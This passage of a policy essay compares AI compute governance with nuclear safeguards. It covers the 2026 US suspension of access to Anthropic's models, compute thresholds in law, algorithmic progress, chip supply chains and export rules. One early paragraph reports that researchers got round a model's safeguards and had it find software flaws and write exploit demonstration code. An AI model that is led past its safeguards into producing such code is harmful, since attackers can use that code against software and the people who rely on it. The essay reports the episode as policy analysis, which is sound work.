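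The order arrived on the afternoon of 12 June. The ban on foreign nationals extended to Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It exempted foreigners with lawful residence in the United States but covered companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone and left its other models running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

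The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws minor. When it later ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If those tests are a fair guide, foreign attackers could get nearly all the capabilities shown in the Amazon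 report from other models, despite the order.

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Harvard Law Review, the department cited two provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). The other is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The first was an odd choice for an order that covered foreigners from every country, and the department did not explain in the letter what the military-intelligence use was.

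It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But customers of Fable 5 receive only its answers, never the weights or the source code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat providing answers as a release.

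The government's best reply may be that enough of a model's answers can help a rival build a similar one, a process called distillation. The same essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. This is a good argument about how to read the current rules, but it is less relevant to the security problem, because distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

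Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and access to the running model. Weights fit the export rules best, but a rule about them would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and not its customers, since a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something already controlled, such as hacking tools. Control of access was the hardest to justify. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

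#### How it ended

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. Three days later the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

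The government attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The episode ended in a negotiated arrangement with one company, and no court had decided whether access to a model is an export.

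### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States had tried to keep software from foreigners before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American law classed encryption products as munitions, and exporters could rarely get a license for software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number.

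*Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a paper from the Washington think tank New America, describes US export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991. People uploaded it only to American websites, but foreigners got it anyway, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export an encryption textbook and a floppy disk containing the same computer code. The department allowed the book but restricted the disk. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish his own encryption method, challenged the controls in court as a restriction on free speech.

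By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and these products were on average as good as American ones. In January 2000 the US government removed most of the export restrictions, including those on published source code. The controls had also weakened security in the United States, because some companies found it too expensive to make separate versions and sold the weak version to everyone. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many web browsers and servers to use the old export-grade keys.

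New America sides with the opponents of the encryption controls, though the history is more mixed. The controls were meant largely to slow the foreign spread of strong encryption, and they kept it out of many mass-market American products for years. But they depended on foreigners being unable to write comparable software, and the basic methods had been public since the 1970s.

Controls on open-weight models would face much the same difficulties. Models are files, people outside the United States make good ones, and export rules already exempt software that is widely available to the public. A government would have to act before publication, and could act only against developers within its jurisdiction. Large models are harder to use once copied than PGP was, because they need far more than a personal computer to run.

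As long as a hosted model's weights stay secret, a government can withdraw the model from a whole country, which it cannot do with a shipment of enriched uranium that has already arrived. People who used Fable 5 reached it only through Anthropic's servers, and the order ended their access within hours. Someone who bought an encryption program in 1995 had it on a disk and could keep using it whatever the government decided, so the failure of the encryption controls is poor evidence that cutting off access to a hosted model cannot work.

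This power is greatest over people who have no good alternative, and using it encourages them to find one. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American order a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for Europe to have its own AI. In the 1990s, American software companies similarly warned that the controls were handing their customers to foreign competitors. The restriction on Claude lasted 18 days, too short a time to show how many users would have left for good.

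## Setting the quantity that matters and the warning time

A government that limits chips has to decide how many are too many and how quickly it must detect a breach of the limit. For nuclear material, the IAEA has set figures for both, which its inspectors use to plan how much to measure and how often to visit.

### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Because the uranium figure counts only uranium-235, the total is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment but 125 kilograms at 20 percent. The IAEA warns in its safeguards glossary against confusing these figures with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Significant quantities also allow for the material a state would unavoidably lose in processing and manufacture.

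The deadlines depend on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's estimates of this time assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made the weapon's non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
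|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

A state could take a significant quantity all at once or a little at a time. Inspectors guard against sudden removal with regular visits. They look for gradual removal by comparing a plant's whole stock with its accounts, usually once a year.

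The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that detection times should roughly match conversion times, but they don't for the material closest to weapon use. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished making weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. Cameras can narrow this gap only if they send their pictures to the IAEA instead of storing them until the inspectors' next visit.

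Some critics also think the quantities are too high. In the 1990s analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a capable state could make a weapon with considerably less, and they urged the IAEA to lower its figures, but the agency has kept them. If the critics are right, inspectors could correctly report that no significant quantity was missing from a plant even though enough material for a weapon was gone. The error might go unnoticed until a state built one. But whichever figure is right today will still be about right in ten years.

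### Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

The nearest AI equivalent is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Lawmakers have set such thresholds, although Panda argued that nobody can define a significant quantity of computing power. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

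California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies above 10^26 FLOP (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Both laws also set an annual revenue threshold of $500 million to identify large developers, according to the Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

These laws impose duties on developers but do not forbid large training runs. Several proposed international agreements would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that four specify thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest, a ban starting at 10^24 FLOP, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants governments to halt the development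 of superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would each set it at 10^27.

The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest, which for plutonium would be the difference between 8 kilograms and 8 tonnes. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their limit is below the computation used to train some open-weight models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones at that scale.

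### Converting computation into chips

Inspectors can't weigh FLOP, so a threshold is useful to them only as a number of chips running for a length of time:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second at peak × share of the peak achieved × seconds)

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak of 10^15 FLOP a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Dividing 10^25 by that gives about 3,200 chips. The other thresholds convert in the same way:

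| Training computation | What happens above it | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10^23 FLOP | The EU may class the model as general-purpose | 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues would ban the run | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU risk duties apply; Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban the run; Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a license | 3,200 |
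| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York rules apply | 32,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban the run | 320,000 |

The number of chips needed depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year needs only about 800 H100s. Partly for this reason, some proposals limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a run. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent use, a cluster at that limit would take almost eight years to reach their cap of 10^27 FLOP on a run, so in practice the speed limit would be the one that constrained developers.

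Scher and colleagues would also prohibit anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored data center. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval. The chip limit would therefore make the ban hard to break, but it would do little to stop people from training above the approval threshold without permission.

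All existing legal thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on those figures.

### How quickly the quantity falls

Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, because developers find better training methods and prepare better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. They measure it by comparing how much computation earlier and later models needed to reach the same level of performance on standard tests.

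Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a fixed performance falls vary widely. The October 2026 review *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a statistical margin of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a little under a threefold fall each year. For more recent models, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

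At the extremes, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the rate at about 1.6-fold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about sixtyfold. The effect on a run that needs 3,200 H100s today would be:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | H100s after one year | H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2,000 | 780 |
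| 3-fold | 1,070 | 120 |
| 6-fold | 530 | 15 |
| 10-fold | 320 | 3 |
| 60-fold | 53 | Less than 1 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach holds the data and the size of the model fixed, which is useful for studying algorithms but too narrow for setting a threshold, since someone evading a limit can also use better data. Ho tries to include the later stages of training, which most other estimates largely miss. The MIRI figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability. Ho also warns that there is little public data and that developers sometimes tune models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

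Small clusters may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In an example Epoch AI gives from the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

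If that pattern holds, a ban on large runs would itself slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer train at the scale where the improvements help most. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about runs 100,000 times larger are extrapolations.

A threefold annual fall is slower than the best guesses for recent models, but it still makes a threshold obsolete quickly. In three years, it would reduce a requirement of 3,200 H100s to about 120. At the 2025 price, the cost would fall from about $100 million to less than $4 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also puts the improvement in chips' performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, which would bring the cost after three years down to about $1.1 million.

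Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research that makes AI more capable in general. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) thinks governments would probably need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems could take over the research, which would make enforcement even harder.

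Regulators could at least see some of the decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match earlier ones with less computation. A regulator could use the same method to find models below a threshold that perform as well as older ones above it. In Epoch AI's example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as the 2020 model GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. This method works only for models that developers release and whose training computation outsiders can estimate.

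### Fine-tuning, distillation and longer inference

A threshold on training also misses ways of improving an existing model. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further, often on a narrow set of examples. California adds this computation to the model's total. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

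For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, about 1,070 H100s could do a third of that computation in 90 days, and most fine-tuning takes far less. Scher and colleagues would set a much stricter limit, banning further training above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with an existing model could still train it on 32 H100s for 90 days if the authorities approved the work.

Distillation can reduce the computation further. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with only 3 percent of the computation used to train BERT. The same reduction for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would bring the run down to fewer than 100 H100s. BERT was tiny by current standards and did much simpler tasks, so the reduction may not carry over to a modern system. But a threshold that counts only the new model's training would leave out the large run that made the distillation possible.

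Developers can also get more from a model without changing its weights. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. On some tests they brought as large an improvement as the transformer did, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This extra inference doesn't count toward a training threshold. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor inference if it can raise a model's abilities to dangerous levels. He adds that if this took a lot of computation, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors might already be watching those.

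### Thresholds for the newest models

Better methods reduce the computation needed for older abilities, but the leading developers use the same methods and add more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in very large training runs, which a threshold can cover. The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

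This is a good reason to use thresholds to identify the developers whose models most need testing, but a weaker reason to use them to keep a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, out of everyone's reach. Over three years, a threshold would have to rise 125-fold to keep covering only the same few leading developers, while one meant to keep covering the same ability would have to fall 27-fold, even at the threefold rate.

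The debate in Europe is mostly about raising the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to a new figure. Ansari notes that expert advisers recommended 10^26. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Commission, also proposed regular reviews. The AI Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. A higher figure would spare ordinary developers from rules meant for the leaders, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023.

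A threshold mainly delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Suppose an ability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 320,000 H100s 90 days. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, about nine years will pass before 16 H100s can produce the same ability in the same time. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take a little over four years. Distillation or a leak of the original weights could end the delay much sooner.

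### Warning times

A developer with ten times as many chips can finish a 90-day training run in nine days, which is within the seven to ten days it takes to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts. If inspectors came once a month, any site with more than about 9,600 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP between two visits.

The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the whole site could work on one run at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than five hours and 10^27 in 19 days. Monthly visits might be frequent enough for a small cluster, but a site like this would need continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips.

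Catching a training run halfway also achieves less than catching a diversion before the weapon parts are ready. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and the saved versions work. If the exponent *a* that relates a model's error to its training computation is 0.05, a model trained with half the computation has an error only about 3.5 percent higher than one from the full run. Inspectors who stopped the run would still have to find the saved weights, and someone might already have copied them.

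Construction gives the longest warning. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a state starting without chips would have to buy and install many of them long before it could train a leading model. The warning is shorter for smaller quantities of chips, since 120 chips need no new building.

A government would have almost no warning time after a model was copied. A one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to cross a fast network link, and a server that reads 5 gigabytes a second from its drives can load it in a little over three minutes. A thief with suitable chips and software could have the model running within an hour. Doing harm with it would take longer, but the IAEA's conversion times also exclude the time needed to assemble or use a weapon. A government that discovered the theft the same day would already be too late to keep the model from running.

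## Controlling supply: enrichment plants and chip factories

Natural uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, though many people believe that nuclear controls work because it is rare. Making a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, about 28 kilograms, takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium, which the world's mines produce in about an hour. But few countries have a plant that can turn natural uranium into weapon material. Governments that want to limit the supply of fissile material therefore control enrichment plants, the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium, and the equipment inside both.

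Enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at around 1,000 revolutions a second, which pushes slightly more of the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them. Producing a significant quantity in a year would take about 6,000 centrifuges of the type Iran first installed. Enriching uranium to 4.5 percent, a normal level for reactor fuel, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a country that can enrich its own reactor fuel is most of the way to weapon material.

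The plutonium that forms in a reactor stays in spent fuel so radioactive that handling it unprotected would be deadly. In a reprocessing plant, machines behind thick shielding cut up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium. The chemistry has been public since the 1950s, and North Korea built its own plant. Export controls can still make reprocessing slower and more expensive.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Khan network

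Article III of the NPT forbids members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agree on two lists of goods and the conditions for exporting them, and each government enforces these through its own licensing laws.

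The trigger list covers nuclear material and goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactors, centrifuges and reprocessing equipment. Exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. Since 1992 the group has asked buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, not just what they import, although it exempted India in 2008. The dual-use list covers industrial goods that can also help make a bomb, including high-strength steel, carbon fiber, vacuum pumps and precision machine tools. The group added this list after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned how much ordinary equipment Iraq had bought for its secret program.

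The main known failure of these controls was a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered parts from workshops in countries outside the Suppliers Group, such as Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Libya ordered enough parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and also received a bomb design.

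American and British intelligence agencies had been following Khan's network for several years when, in October 2003, the two governments had a ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later and handed over evidence about its suppliers, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Intelligence agencies, rather than export officials, had exposed the network, which by then had been selling for more than 15 years.

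Khan could copy the designs easily, but his customers still had to obtain and assemble the machines. After about six years of buying, Libya had put together only a few small groups of centrifuges. Iran had more engineers and more time, and it built a working plant from the same designs.

### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Nearly all the world's most advanced processors come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company, which makes them on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It prints the circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs roughly $200 million and produces the light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. TSMC needs hundreds of steps and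 about three months to finish a wafer.

AI processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative that matches its scale and its yield, the share of chips that work.

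They also think nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. The builder would need ASML's machines, and ASML knows who bought them and sends engineers to maintain them. The factory would also need thousands of workers, a great deal of electricity and regular deliveries of specialized chemicals. A small centrifuge plant, by contrast, can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

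Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true for the next few years. It will become less true if the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, because a smaller and simpler factory could then make good enough chips. Even that factory would be easier to find than a data center using its chips. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production, since there are so few plants.

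However, no treaty forbids China from making AI chips, so it does not need a secret factory. The most likely way around the current controls is for China to build its own chip industry openly.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

A treaty could tie chip exports to safeguards, as the NPT does for nuclear exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement of this kind. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that later complied could regain access. The agreement would also cover the most advanced equipment for making these chips, but almost no other hardware. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the chips it covers make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

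In return for accepting safeguards, a buyer could import advanced chips in bulk. Belfield expects continued access to be a strong incentive because chips go out of date so quickly. The agency would also promote research and help share the benefits of AI, much as NPT members keep access to civilian nuclear technology. Exporters would have reason to join because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut companies that followed the rules. Only a few exporting countries would have to take part at first, since the companies that control the key steps in chipmaking are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

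Belfield accepts that the agreement would share some of the NPT's faults. It would divide states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. It would also encourage smuggling and the development of rival chip industries. He replies that export controls already encourage both, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access.

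In 2026, the United States allowed some advanced chips to go to China, but the Chinese government held most of them back. This counts against part of the argument, because offering chips gives exporters little influence over a government that would rather make its own.

### American export rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every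 shipment. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that American customers have received.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Running together at 40 percent of peak speed, those 600,000 chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 48 days.

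The United States has tightened its rules for Chinese companies abroad. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply a company headquartered in China, even at its sites outside China. Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centers owned by others. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to stop this.

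The new rule applies when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips could do just under 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of their peak speed.

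With the November changes, the main rules are:

| Export | American rule |
|---|---|
| Chips up to about the H200's level, from the United States to a customer in China | License required; officials decide case by case |
| More powerful chips to China | License required; officials normally refuse |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company in another country | License required; officials normally refuse |
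| Chips for a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing | License required |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | License required, except for qualifying American companies |

The November rule also abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights. The Diffusion Rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Five months after the Commerce Department restricted access to Claude by letter, its standing rules again mostly cover hardware.

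### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, relies heavily on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometer generation of chips, which TSMC first mass-produced in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of an H100, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The Council's older forecast put Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions.

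High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's AI chip output more than processor manufacturing does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, but identified memory as the bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had to depend on Chinese-made memory.

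Huawei's production can grow even as it falls as a share of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's output grows at that rate, Huawei could make a quarter more in a year and still fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

China already has enough chips for very large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of peak speed, the site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days and one of 10^26 in about four weeks. Export controls have therefore not kept China below the thresholds in European and American law, but they can limit how many such runs Chinese companies do and how many people their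 models can serve.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese production?

Some critics think the controls have pushed China to build the industry they were supposed to hold back. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). In September the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and adds that scarcity probably encouraged many of the new methods Chinese developers have since published. If so, the controls may also have reduced how many chips everyone else needs.

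But a correlation can't show how quickly China would have moved without the controls. Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry well before 2022. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that China will build that industry whether or not Americans sell it chips. The essay compares a chip to a generator, which its maker can't control after the sale. Anthropic and Google both used to depend on Nvidia's chips but moved much of their work to other chips without being told to by any government. Chinese companies, under pressure from Beijing, have more reason to switch. Just Security would rather American companies rent out computing power, since a supplier can cut off a rental, but the November rule now restricts large rentals as well.

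The argument that controls backfire is stronger for chips than for the equipment and memory used to make them. Huawei gains customers when the United States blocks sales of Nvidia chips, but it has trouble making enough chips for them because the United States and its allies also block sales of lithography machines and memory. Huawei admits that it can't meet demand, so losing a competitor does little to raise its output now, although the extra revenue can help pay for factories later. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the equipment controls make large-scale production more expensive and that leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. On present evidence, the controls on equipment and memory are slowing China down, while the effect of blocking chip sales is less certain.

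Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies control chip manufacturing is getting shorter. The chip features most useful for checking a treaty could take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread, which may be about as long as that period lasts.

### How long plutonium and chips last

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so a hidden store would lose less than 3 percent in a thousand years. Uranium-235 lasts far longer. Ending production therefore does not reduce existing fissile material. Many modern weapons also contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the force of the explosion. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so countries with such weapons have to keep replacing it.

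Chips wear out faster still. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year and half in just over seven years. The real rate is probably lower, because technicians can return some faulty chips to service, and chips that stay switched off should last longer.

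Hidden chips become outdated well before they fail. If the computing capacity added worldwide each year keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow 16-fold in three years. A stock equal to 1 percent of the capacity added this year would then equal about 0.06 percent of the capacity added three years from now. This is why Belfield considers advanced chips hard to stockpile and thinks cutting off new ones would keep a state from competing with the leaders.

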